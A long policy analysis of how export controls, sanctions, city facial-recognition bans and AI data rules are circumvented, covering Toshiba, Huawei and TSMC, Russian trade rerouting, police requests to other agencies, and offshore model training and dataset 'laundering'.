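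In 1987 Japan amended the law to allow export controls for international security. It raised the maximum prison term from three years to five, extended the maximum export ban on an offender from one year to three, and made attempted diversion an offence. The ministry increased its licensing staff from 40 to 103 and asked exporters to set up internal compliance programmes. Nearly 2,200 did, but officials had approved only about 700 of the programmes by the time of the Nomos review. Norway closed Kongsberg Trade and proposed extending the time limit for prosecuting export offences from two years to ten.

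At Versailles in January 1988, CoCom's members agreed to control fewer items and enforce the remaining controls more strictly, Lachica and Browning (1988) reported in *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. The American plan also called for tougher national penalties, more inspectors and shared intelligence on suspicious traders. Japan's support for stricter enforcement mattered to the others because European governments had used Japanese sales as an excuse for their own. A lawyer for Toshiba said they had now lost that excuse.

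Many members of Congress wanted to ban Toshiba's products. President Reagan opposed the bills. In a September 1987 statement, he blamed weak national control systems and asked allied governments to fix them (Reagan Library, 1987). Toshiba's American customers also lobbied against a ban. Apple, for instance, depended on Toshiba for a printer it could not buy elsewhere.

Congress's 1988 law let the United States punish a foreign company for breaking another country's export rules, if those rules came from CoCom. The president had to exclude a serious offender from government contracts and the American market for two to five years. The ban also covered the offender's parent company, which was exempt only if it had not knowingly broken the rules and its home government ran an effective control system. This gave large companies a reason to want strict enforcement at home.

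Toshiba itself received a fairly light penalty. Reagan's order of December 1988 barred both subsidiaries and their parent companies from US government contracts for three years, but banned imports only from the subsidiaries (Reagan Library, 1988). Toshiba could therefore keep selling its televisions and computers to Americans.

There is good evidence that Japan enforced its export controls more seriously, but not that fewer goods were diverted. Japan added staff and lengthened prison sentences, but nobody had a reliable count of the illegal sales that went undetected. The Cold War ended soon afterwards, and CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also leaves licensing decisions to its members.

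### Following the tools

BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on the Entity List in May 2019. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell Huawei American goods, or foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25 percent. The rule did not cover Huawei's best chips because they contained too little of that content. Huawei's design company, HiSilicon, designed them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made them in Taiwan. TSMC is a *foundry*, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

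TSMC's factories relied on American machines. The foreign direct product rule relies on this kind of dependence. It covers certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools, but only for particular combinations of product, destination, user and use, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

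The rule applies US export law to a chip that meets two conditions, even if the chip contains no American part and never enters the United States. First, the foundry made the chip directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment is itself a product of such technology. Second, the chip is going to a customer, country or use that the rule names. A chip that meets both conditions may need a licence.

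The first version of the rule for Huawei, in May 2020, applied only if Huawei had designed the chip. The law firm Davis Polk said it targeted Huawei's access to semiconductor designs and chipsets that depended on American technology or manufacturing equipment. If Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed a phone processor and TSMC made it with American tools, TSMC needed a licence to deliver it to Huawei. But if the Taiwanese company MediaTek designed a similar processor for general sale, TSMC could make it with the same tools and MediaTek could sell it to Huawei without a licence. Huawei could therefore replace its own chips with another company's, and the press soon reported that it was in talks with MediaTek.

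BIS removed the design condition on 17 August 2020. The rule then covered any foreign chip made with the specified American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale, or if the seller knew the chip would go into a Huawei product. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule* points out that this brought in a wide range of off-the-shelf products. BIS also listed another 38 Huawei affiliates, bringing the total to 153, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. Both measures were needed, because Huawei could otherwise have bought through a renamed affiliate or switched to a substitute chip.

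### Huawei's losses and recovery

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020, when the grace period for earlier orders ended. Huawei had stockpiled chips, which delayed the damage. It had briefly been the world's largest smartphone seller that summer, but in November it sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, to a group of buyers that the restrictions did not cover. Huawei's revenue fell and later recovered, according to its annual reports.

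| Year | Huawei revenue (billion yuan) |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | 859 |
| 2020 | 891 |
| 2021 | 637 |
| 2022 | 642 |
| 2023 | 704 |
| 2024 | 862 |

Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, and its revenue from consumer products halved. The chip rule explains only part of the fall, because Huawei no longer had Honor's sales and its phones had already lost Google's apps under the 2019 listing. But the timing of the losses and their concentration in phones strongly suggest that losing TSMC did great harm. The United States limited the harm by licensing some sales. Qualcomm, for example, could sell Huawei 4G chips but not 5G chips.

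In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new HiSilicon processor. The research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and concluded that China's largest foundry, SMIC, had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process, a generation TSMC had introduced about five years earlier. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, but it still had foreign equipment and could buy more of the less restricted kinds. By 2024 Huawei's revenue was slightly above its 2019 level, though much of the growth came from newer businesses such as car technology.

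The August 2020 rule closed the gap it was meant to close, in that MediaTek did not become Huawei's new source of advanced phone chips. The rule imposed a loss on Huawei that lasted about three years, but it also gave Huawei and SMIC a very strong reason to work together. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how far they remain behind TSMC, a lag that matters more for AI chips than for phones.

### Chips for Sophgo

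A foundry can refuse an order from Huawei only if it knows that the order is Huawei's. In October 2024 TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order appeared to match the silicon in the 910B. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of the main pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend 910B processor, and that all of them had ended up with Huawei. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two of these pieces, so the supply was enough for about a million 910Cs before assembly losses. If those figures are right, one customer's orders undid much of what the rule had achieved for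 AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had already given foundries warning signs to look for. One, added in 2023, was a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory used in AI processors. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this did not work well enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the legal limit on performance. A customer could also order a piece of silicon just below the warning level and have another company assemble it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes prevented the foundry from studying the design file, and the file did not always reveal the chip's performance.

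The rule that BIS issued in January 2025 reverses the starting assumption. If a foundry makes a logic chip with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with newer transistor shapes, the law now presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry must treat it as one unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

- The designer is on a list that the US government has vetted, or meets conditions for temporary authorisation. The first list had 33 names, among them Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek.
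- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company gives the same confirmation. BIS initially approved 24 such companies.

(The limit is higher in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory, at 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.)

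The transistor count comes from a multiplication that doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. If a manufacturing process can fit 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a piece of silicon measuring 300 square millimetres counts as having 27 billion, which is below the limit. If the packager joins two of these pieces, the product has 54 billion, and the presumption stands. The foundry knows its own process and can measure the silicon, and the packager knows how many pieces went into the product.

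A designer not yet on the approved list could qualify for temporary authorisation if it was headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and neither its location nor its ultimate parent's headquarters was in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The designer also had to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passed to BIS every quarter. The foundry's questionnaire covers, for example, whether a customer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight forwarder as the final destination. Under the original text, from April 2026 a designer had to apply for approval to keep this status, which then lasted only 180 days.

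The rule's main design is stronger than the customer checks that failed to catch shell companies. A foundry no longer has to judge whether an unknown designer is telling the truth, because the rule presumes that designer's chips are restricted. The temporary authorisation is weaker because it relies partly on where a designer is headquartered. An independent Taiwanese designer could still act for a Chinese customer if the foundry's questions did not reveal it. BIS also put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Public evidence doesn't show how many diversions the presumption has prevented.

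### The detour into Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners banned the export of a long list of goods to Russia. The United States also wrote foreign direct product rules for Russia, but exempted countries that adopted similar controls. The exemption avoided much of the conflict with allies that such rules usually cause, and German exporters, for example, answered to German officials. The coalition did not include Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, China or Russia's neighbours in Central Asia.

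Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Armenia belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods that reach Bishkek can continue to Moscow without passing an ordinary customs border. In *The Eurasian Roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) used monthly trade data by product to compare Western exports to Russia with exports to these neighbours before and after the invasion. They also compared sanctioned products with others, because industrial growth in Kyrgyzstan would not by itself explain a particular demand for goods that Russia could no longer buy. They concluded that some goods were reaching Russia through these countries, though the diverted trade was small compared with the fall in direct trade.

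EU exports to Russia fell from about €89 billion in 2021 to €38 billion in 2023, while EU exports to Kyrgyzstan rose from less than €0.3 billion to around €2.7 billion. Even if all the additional goods had gone on to Russia, the Kyrgyz route would have replaced only about 5 percent of the lost trade. Goods also reached Russia through other countries, and some exports surely stayed in their declared destinations. Trade statistics don't track individual shipments, so they can't show exactly how much was diverted.

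The total is also a poor guide to military supply, because a small shipment of chips can matter more than a large one of furniture. The Kyiv School of Economics and the Yermak-McFaul group, an international panel of sanctions experts, estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of goods found in or needed for weapons in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent less than before the sanctions. Many of the goods came from Western companies but reached Russia through sellers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, so the controls had rerouted this trade far more than they had reduced it.

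Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, while the prices of similar goods sold to other countries rose by 9 percent. At those prices, the same spending buys much less equipment, so import figures in dollars understate the controls' effect. Part of the rise could be because Russia bought better versions of the same products, which customs categories don't distinguish.

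### Threatening the banks

Governments had tried to stop the resellers by listing them one at a time, but new ones kept appearing. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order aimed at the banks that handled their payments. If a foreign bank processed a significant transaction for Russia's military industry, the US Treasury could now cut off its access to accounts at American banks or freeze its property. This is a *secondary sanction*, which penalises a foreigner for dealings that need not involve the United States. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of Russia's military industry to cover almost everyone it had sanctioned under its main Russia programme.

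The threat to punish banks worked quickly, before the Treasury had carried it out against any of them. Banks in Turkey, the Emirates and China delayed payments, asked for more documents or closed Russian accounts. Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, which many Chinese exporters to Russia had used, told customers in February 2024 that it would stop handling payments for that trade. Banks could not easily tell whether a bearing was for a tractor or a tank, so many refused lawful payments too.

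Turkish exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier. Chinese exports to Russia, which had grown for most of the previous two years, fell by about 16 percent in March and 14 percent in April. Some fall was likely anyway, since spring 2023 had been unusually strong, but payment trouble also contributed. Russia's central bank named it as a reason for weaker imports.

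Traders then turned to small regional banks with little American business, to the Shanghai branch of the Russian bank VTB, and to agents who moved the money for a commission. Chinese exports to Russia were about 4 percent higher in 2024 than in 2023. The order did not stop the trade, but it made it slower and more expensive for most of a year, and it may have cut military goods by more than the total shows.

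### Chokepoints, dollars and resentment

The foreign direct product rule needs a supply chokepoint, meaning a product that the target must have and that only a few companies can make. TSMC could not replace its American machines in any reasonable time, so it obeyed. The ordinary chips in Russian missiles had no comparable chokepoint, because thousands of distributors sold them. Threatening banks can put indirect pressure on those distributors, but it works only on banks that have more to lose in New York than they can earn from Russia, so a small bank on the Chinese border may still take the business.

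Targets can also reduce their need for the dollar. In a 2023 study, Chupilkin, Javorcik, Peeva and Plekhanov found that the share of Russian imports priced in Chinese yuan rose from 3 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2022. Pricing in yuan makes it easier to give Russian trade to banks that have no dollar business, though the Treasury can still threaten the dollar business of any bank that does.

Allies have long objected to the United States applying its export controls abroad. In 1982 Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver the equipment, and he withdrew the measures within five months. At the time of the Toshiba affair the United States was the only CoCom member that controlled re-exports, which Wrubel says some of the others saw as an infringement of their sovereignty.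 Japan opposed extraterritorial law so strongly that the Nomos Corporation thought the country was unlikely ever to adopt such controls formally.

Some governments have gone further and passed *blocking laws*, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign rules. The European Union adopted one in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. Large European companies still left Iran, because losing the American market would have cost them much more than a European fine. China introduced blocking rules in 2021, which may be more effective because a company with factories and customers in China can't treat a Chinese penalty as a minor expense.

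Export controls do their slowest damage when customers design out American technology so that American law no longer applies to them. Reagan's officials knew about this. The Reagan Library file *Problems with Export Controls from Viewpoint of U.S. Competitiveness* lists "Engineering U.S. components out of the system" among the problems. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that controls might cost American companies as much as $11 billion a year in lost sales, as Lachica and Browning reported, and 52 percent of the exporters it polled said they had lost business. Exporters have an interest in blaming regulation for lost orders, so the poll probably overstates the problem.

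China is now trying to build alternative suppliers across the whole chip industry. In its 2024 rule, BIS describes Chinese efforts to fund domestic makers of chip equipment and build new plants in response to the controls. But BIS also says Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades, so the controls can't be the only cause. The controls did change the incentives of private Chinese companies, many of which had preferred to buy better foreign machines while they could.

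## City bans on facial recognition and police requests to other agencies, 2019 to 2026

From 2019, American cities began to forbid their police to use facial recognition, citing privacy, accuracy and racial bias. The software compares a face in a photograph, often a still from a security camera, with a database of known faces and returns the closest matches. Many neighbouring forces, state agencies and private companies kept it, and they could often run a search for an officer in a city with a ban without breaking any rule of their own. That officer may need only to email the next town, whereas getting chips to Huawei or machine tools to Leningrad took money and planning.

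### What San Francisco forbade

San Francisco was the first American city to ban its departments from using facial recognition, as Mehrotra (2019) reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*. The ordinance originally made it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology, or "any information obtained from" it, according to the text reproduced by the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for limits on federal power.

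The word "obtain" in the ordinance covers the result of a search regardless of who ran it. If the ordinance had said only "use", a detective could have argued that a neighbouring force used the software and she only read its email.

The city soon made the text less clear. By December 2019 the ban covered facial recognition, and information from it, "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019). Amendments that month let departments keep devices with built-in facial recognition, such as phones that unlock with a face, as long as nobody used that function. A neighbouring town's software is not city-issued, so a lawyer could argue that the ban doesn't cover its results.

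San Francisco's ban probably prevents city departments from asking outsiders for facial recognition results. The city's current Administrative Code has an exception for results that a department receives unintentionally, provided that it did not "request or solicit" them and logs them in its annual surveillance report. The exception would have little purpose if departments were free to ask for results. The police department also told its officers in January 2021 that the ban covered information from "city or non-city entities".

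By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted for bans, by a trade association's count. *The Markup* had already examined 17 of them in *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021). In Pittsburgh, a councillor warned his colleagues in 2020 that their bill was "window dressing", because the city's police could get searches through the state of Pennsylvania. (Pittsburgh's police say they do not use facial recognition.)

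### Emails to Daly City and Leander

San Francisco's breaches are public because the ordinance requires departments to report on their surveillance. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the city's supervisors about four requests by two officers. In May 2020 one officer twice sent photographs of suspects in robberies and an assault to a *fusion centre*, an office where police forces and other agencies pool intelligence. In June 2021 the other officer asked the fusion centre, and then the police in neighbouring Daly City, to identify a man suspected of a stabbing. None of the searches found a match. An officer recognised the stabbing suspect after the department circulated ordinary alerts.

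MacMillan (2024), who investigated such requests for the *Washington Post*, counts five searches, apparently because one request covered two crimes. A police spokesman told him the requests broke the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them.

The department's report to the supervisors emphasised training. The ban took effect in July 2019, but the first training session on it was in September 2020, after the first officer's requests. A lack of training doesn't explain the second officer's two requests, because he made them about five months after the department had sent every member the January 2021 bulletin. Internal investigators or the city's police oversight agency examined all the requests. The city imposed no penalty on the department, which would not say whether it had disciplined anyone. In a 2023 resolution, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors recorded the requests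 and the department's promise of better training.

Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that police commonly used a less obvious method, sending "be on the lookout" flyers to other forces, which might run the photographs through their own software and send back a name. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In a 2020 case, the regional fusion centre sent San Francisco police a facial recognition lead on a man they later charged with illegally firing a gun. The police said that they had not asked for the search and had identified him by other means. An unrequested result can be lawful under the ordinance, so the legality of such a case may depend on whether police asked for the search, which they could do in an unrecorded phone call.

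Austin's city council tried to prevent workarounds in its June 2020 ban by also prohibiting the use of "information obtained" from facial recognition, unless the city manager approves it in a case of imminent danger. Austin police nevertheless received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. In at least six cases between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers sent emails explicitly asking for a search. In at least seven others, Leander police sent results without a clear request.

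Leander police used Clearview AI, which has collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites and which European regulators have fined. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and an Austin detective wrote to him that the robbery unit had recommended him. Unlike San Francisco's searches, some of Austin's appear to have produced matches. One man whose picture a search returned was later charged with aggravated assault. Another, accused of an armed robbery, said he was innocent, though prosecutors pointed to a matching tattoo and clothing. An Austin police spokeswoman said that neither the department nor the city had authorised the searches, and that the department would review them.

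These searches violated the bans rather than exploiting a gap in them, because both cities had written their bans to cover results from outside sources. There may have been more searches than those known. The police department itself reported San Francisco's, while Austin's were found through public records requests and leaked documents, which would not reveal a request made by phone.

### Project NOLA

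New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after a local news site reported that the police had been using it despite years of denials (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020). In 2022 the council allowed police to use it again, but only as a last resort and only to investigate crimes that had already happened. The proposal had required a judge's approval before each request, but the council removed that condition after judges said they needed to understand the technology better (The Lens, *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, 2022).

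Meanwhile, the police were getting live alerts from the private camera network of Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. In Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), Lagarde said that the network has about 5,000 cameras on homes, shops, churches and other private buildings, and that about 200 of them can recognise faces. When the authorities publicly announce that they are looking for someone over a serious crime, Lagarde or a colleague adds the person to a list. The cameras compare passers-by with the list, and an app sends possible matches and their locations to officers' phones.

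*New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that New Orleans officers received these alerts for about two years despite a city policy against using automated facial recognition for surveillance. The network had no formal agreement with the city. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, while the *Washington Post* was asking whether they were legal.

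District Attorney Jason Williams defended the arrangement by comparing Lagarde to a resident who reports a crime she sees from her window. Police can act on tips from the public, but a resident doesn't check every face on Bourbon Street against a list of suspects, and officers don't install an app to receive her reports. San Francisco regulates this kind of partner more directly. City departments generally need approval from the Board of Supervisors for even an oral agreement under which an outsider regularly supplies surveillance data. A separate San Francisco Police Department (2023) policy prohibits officers from using facial recognition with private cameras or their footage.

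Kirkpatrick asked the council to loosen the law. Two councillors proposed allowing live facial recognition in searches for missing people and investigations of 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. One of them withdrew the proposal in August 2025, and his mayoral campaign said it needed more study. The cameras stayed on during the police pause. Louisiana State Police and federal agencies, including the US Marshals Service, were still receiving alerts that summer, according to Lagarde. Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, a critical article from August 2026, describes the network as still operating and growing.

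### The fire marshal's search

The New York Police Department (NYPD) may use facial recognition, but its policy normally limits searches to its own collection of arrest and parole photographs. A senior official must approve any wider search case by case. In 2024 the department could not identify a young man accused of hitting someone with a hard object that April, so it published his picture. On 3 June a fire marshal emailed an NYPD detective that he had run the picture "through our facial" and found a high-school graduation photograph.

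According to the judge's ruling, which FindLaw publishes as *The People of the State of New York, v. Zuhdi A*, the marshal used the fire department's Clearview licence and sent the detective links to the results. He offered to find the suspect's driving-licence photograph if the detective could get a name. The detective supplied one, and the marshal sent the photograph, which the police could not normally get without a court order. For reasons prosecutors could not adequately explain, the NYPD then digitally altered the length of the man's neck in the photograph before showing it to the complainant as part of a set.

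Prosecutors said the marshal had seen the picture and acted on his own initiative. The judge was not convinced, because the emails mentioned an earlier phone call without showing who had made it. She found that the search clearly violated NYPD policy and that the detective had tacitly approved it. Fire marshals in New York have police powers, so she treated the marshal as part of the investigation, and prosecutors therefore had to disclose his records. They had not done enough to obtain those records or several other kinds of evidence. In June 2025 she dismissed the case because the prosecution had used 187 days and the law allowed 183.

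The Legal Aid Society, whose lawyers had defended the young man, wrote to the police department's inspector general in 2025 to request an investigation of other ways around the policy (*Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies*). It alleged that an intelligence unit sometimes found matches after the department's official facial recognition section had found none. In one such case, police arrested a man who did not fit the victim's description. Legal Aid did not know whether the unit had searched other databases or edited the photographs, but said it had reason to believe that some searches used a regional drug task force's collection. Legal Aid says it has also sued the fire department for its facial recognition records.

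### Licence plates and federal immigration agents

Police agencies share much more licence-plate data. Flock Safety, an American company, supplies cameras that photograph passing cars and record their plates. A police department can share its cameras with chosen agencies, with its whole state, or with a national network whose members can search one another's data. A detective can therefore look for a car on thousands of cameras that the detective's department doesn't own.

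Several states bar local police from helping with civil immigration enforcement or sharing license plate data for it. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported on search logs obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois. The logs showed more than 4,000 searches that state and local police around the country had run for federal agents or for a possible immigration purpose. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract at the time with Flock, the license plate reader company, but its agents could ask a local officer who had a login.

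In October 2025 the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights described three ways federal immigration agencies had obtained data from Washington police departments. At least eight departments had shared their networks directly with the US Border Patrol at some point that year. The Border Patrol also appeared to have had access to data from at least ten departments that had not explicitly agreed to share it. In other cases, officers ran searches on behalf of immigration agencies. State law restricts help with civil immigration enforcement, but each route needs a different fix. A police chief can turn off direct sharing, but only the company can stop access the chief doesn't know about, and neither step prevents an officer from running a search for an immigration agency.

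Illinois has prohibited sharing licence plate data for immigration enforcement since 2024. In August 2025 an audit by its secretary of state found that Flock had broken the law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock said it had been running limited pilot programmes with federal agencies, admitted communicating poorly about them, and paused them nationwide. This is one of the clearest cases of a remedy closing a known gap, because the audit led the company itself to cut off the access.

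A 2015 California statute lets public agencies share license plate data only with other public agencies. The state's attorney general interprets this to mean only agencies in California. In October 2025 he sued the city of El Cajon for sharing its data with police in more than two dozen other states. El Cajon's police disagree with his interpretation and say the sharing helps solve crimes.

San Francisco had a similar problem. The San Francisco Standard reported in September 2025 that agencies outside California had searched the city's Flock data about 1.6 million times, and had marked at least 19 of those searches as related to ICE. The true number may be much higher, because officers can enter a vague reason such as "investigation". The City and County of San Francisco (2022) also listed the regional fusion centre as an official recipient of the police's plate reader data.

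### Favours, task forces and contracts

Informal favours between officers are the hardest arrangement to regulate, because they need no agreement or payment and often the only record is an email. A written agreement between agencies is easier to regulate, since a council can demand to see it and refuse to renew it. Fusion centres are in between. They exist to share information, so an analyst who finds a match will usually pass it on, whatever the rules in the recipient's city.

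A city officer may spend years on a joint task force, such as a federal drug or fugitive team, with access to federal databases and both a federal supervisor and a city chief. If she searches for a face on the task force's computer, it may be unclear whether her city's ban applies. In the New York case, the marshal's email signature listed him as a member of the fire department, a task force officer for the federal firearms agency and a liaison to a drug-trafficking programme.

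A contract with a private firm gives a city some control, because the contract can specify who sees the data and what the firm must log. Project NOLA supplied its alerts without a contract. Lagarde argued that his independence protected residents, since he would refuse immigration searches and did not let the police search the system themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana replied that ICE could subpoena his data.

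### The police case

Criminals cross city boundaries, so police forces have good reason to help one another. A ban on receiving information can leave a detective not knowing who a suspect is, even though another agency knows. Mike Sena, who runs the Northern California fusion centre, told MacMillan that his staff were not trying to make anyone violate a policy, but that if they identified a potential murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it". Kirkpatrick said that facial recognition had helped her department identify one of ten prisoners who escaped from a New Orleans jail in May 2025. She says in Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* that the department has seen the benefit of immediate alerts.

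These arguments are strongest in emergencies, and a city can write an exception for those, as Austin did. They are weaker for routine cases, such as the public lewdness case in Legal Aid's letter, which ended with the arrest of the wrong man. By May 2024, at least seven innocent Americans had sued over arrests in which facial recognition played a part, and six of them were Black. If a city banned the technology because it produces false matches, a search by a neighboring town carries the same risk, or a greater one if the detective who receives the result has not been trained to judge it.

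### What has worked

Bans on receiving facial recognition results are necessary, but officers in San Francisco and Austin broke them. Nobody has published a reliable count of searches before and after a ban, so these cases can't show whether the bans reduced facial recognition overall. They do show the value of compulsory reporting. San Francisco's council learned of the requests from its own police, while in Austin a newspaper revealed them.

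Excluding the evidence rarely fits these cases, though it may sound like a stronger deterrent. Police treat a match as a lead and then build the case on other evidence, such as a witness picking the suspect out of a set of photographs. Cities also usually can't write their state's rules of evidence. And in *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the US Supreme Court declined to exclude evidence from an arrest that had violated state law but not the Constitution, so breaking a city ordinance is unlikely to be enough on its own to get evidence excluded.

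Disclosure looks more promising, because detectives who know the defence will see their emails have a reason not to send them. MacMillan found that in most places prosecutors don't have to tell defendants that software identified them. But according to EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in *State v. Miles*, New Jersey's Supreme Court held in that case that defendants will usually need certain basic information about the search to get a fair trial, though it rejected a fixed checklist. In New York, prosecutors lost a case because of the disclosure rules, even though the judge never excluded the search.

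Audit logs allow this kind of checking on a large scale. Reporters and researchers found the immigration searches through Flock's logs, which record who searched and the reason they gave. But logs only help if someone outside the department reads them, and they don't show whether the stated reason was true. Clearview forbids customers to share their access with other agencies, and in 2023 it announced limits on exporting results, but the Leander officer appears to have kept pasting images into emails.

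Turning off sharing by default would protect cities that never meant to open their data to the whole country. Each department would have to choose its partners, which takes less work than checking millions of searches afterwards. The Washington findings suggest that this works only if the company also respects the setting, and officers can still run searches on someone else's behalf.

Private lawsuits have had mixed results because the underlying laws differ so much. San Francisco's ordinance lets people affected by a violation sue the city for a court order but not for damages, and only after giving the city 30 days to correct the problem, which is hard to do once a search is finished. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue companies for damages. The ACLU used that law against Clearview, which agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop selling its face database to most private companies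 nationwide and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. Because the settlement covered every police force in the state, officers in one Illinois town couldn't ask a neighboring town's force to run a Clearview search for them.

Some bans have since been weakened. Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* reported that in 2022 Virginia's legislators were working to repeal the state's partial ban, with amendments that would make the state police a "resource" for local forces. San Francisco still has its ban, but in March 2024 its voters let police use other new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

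Legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson told French that it is very hard to restrict access to data that a government has collected lawfully. Experts she interviewed said the only real protection against ICE was not to collect the data. San Diego moved in that direction in November 2026, when its council voted to end the city's surveillance cameras, according to McWhinney (2026), *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*.

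Local police can also get facial recognition from the federal government without their city buying anything. Anderson (2026) reports in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that a Department of Homeland Security document outlines plans to give local police the app that immigration agents use, and that some already have it. If San Francisco police used the app on a federal phone, they could argue that the city's ban doesn't apply because neither the app nor the phone is "City-issued". They could also argue that the 2024 change lets them use the app for a year before the supervisors have a say.

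## Training, data and fine-tuning moved offshore, 2021 to 2026

An AI developer may need outside help only once, because it can bring the finished model home and keep using it, whereas an Austin detective had to ask another police force every time a face needed identifying. Chinese firms have trained models in Malaysia on chips that American rules keep out of China. Copyright and privacy law can also give developers a reason to work abroad.

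Fine-tuning is the easiest stage to move. Suppose a company wants to adapt a freely available model using data that its own country's law bars it from using. It hires a contractor in a country that allows the work. The contractor downloads the model, trains it and sends back the result, which may be only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights often less than 1 percent of the model's size. The company can then run the adapted model at home. Alternatively, the model can stay abroad, and the company can use it over the network or have the contractor run it and send only the answers.

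The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to a company established in the EU wherever it processes personal data, so a Berlin company can't escape it simply by renting servers in Virginia. Copyright law is easier to avoid because it generally depends on where the copying takes place.

### Datasets from universities and non-profits

A developer can also let someone else collect the data. In September 2022 Meta announced Make-A-Video, a model that generates short videos from text. *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos* (Willison, 2022) describes a search engine Willison built for 10 million of the clips that Meta appeared to have used, all previews scraped from the stock-footage company Shutterstock. Researchers at Oxford University, not Meta, had assembled the collection, for academic work.

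The image generator Stable Diffusion has a similar history. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled LAION-5B, a dataset that lists more than five billion web images with their captions. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* explains that LAION drew on the archive of another non-profit, Common Crawl, and that nearly 155 million of the images came from Pinterest and 140 million from Shopify. Stability AI, the London company that released Stable Diffusion, had helped pay for LAION's computing and supplied computing to the Munich university researchers who worked on the model.

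Andy Baio, a programmer and writer who had built a search tool for LAION's images with Willison, called this practice "data laundering". He argued that universities and non-profits collect material under rules and customs meant for scholarship, and that companies then use it in commercial products without having to answer for the scraping.

EU copyright law partly addresses this problem. It lets research organisations copy works to analyse them, even if the owners object. But an organisation loses this right if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg for copying one of his pictures while building a dataset. In September 2024 the court ruled for LAION, which had published the dataset free for anyone to use. Kneschke had not shown that a company had that kind of influence over LAION and access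 to its results. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025.

The Hamburg ruling protects LAION but not necessarily the companies that use its work. LAION-5B contains links to pictures, so a developer that trains on it has to download the pictures and needs its own legal basis for copying them. LAION saves the developer a lot of work, and perhaps some criticism, but can't pass on its research exemption.

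There is also a good argument for letting academics build these collections. Willison could search the Shutterstock clips, and Baio could examine LAION's images, because the researchers had published what they gathered. Many companies keep their training data secret, so if lawmakers stopped researchers from publishing such datasets, companies might do the same scraping themselves without outsiders knowing what they had taken.

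### Getty Images and the border

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alleging mainly that Stability had copied its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers copying done in the United Kingdom, and by the 2025 trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training there. It dropped the claim, which also ended a related claim about its database rights, according to Hogan Lovells' *United Kingdom*, a summary of the case.

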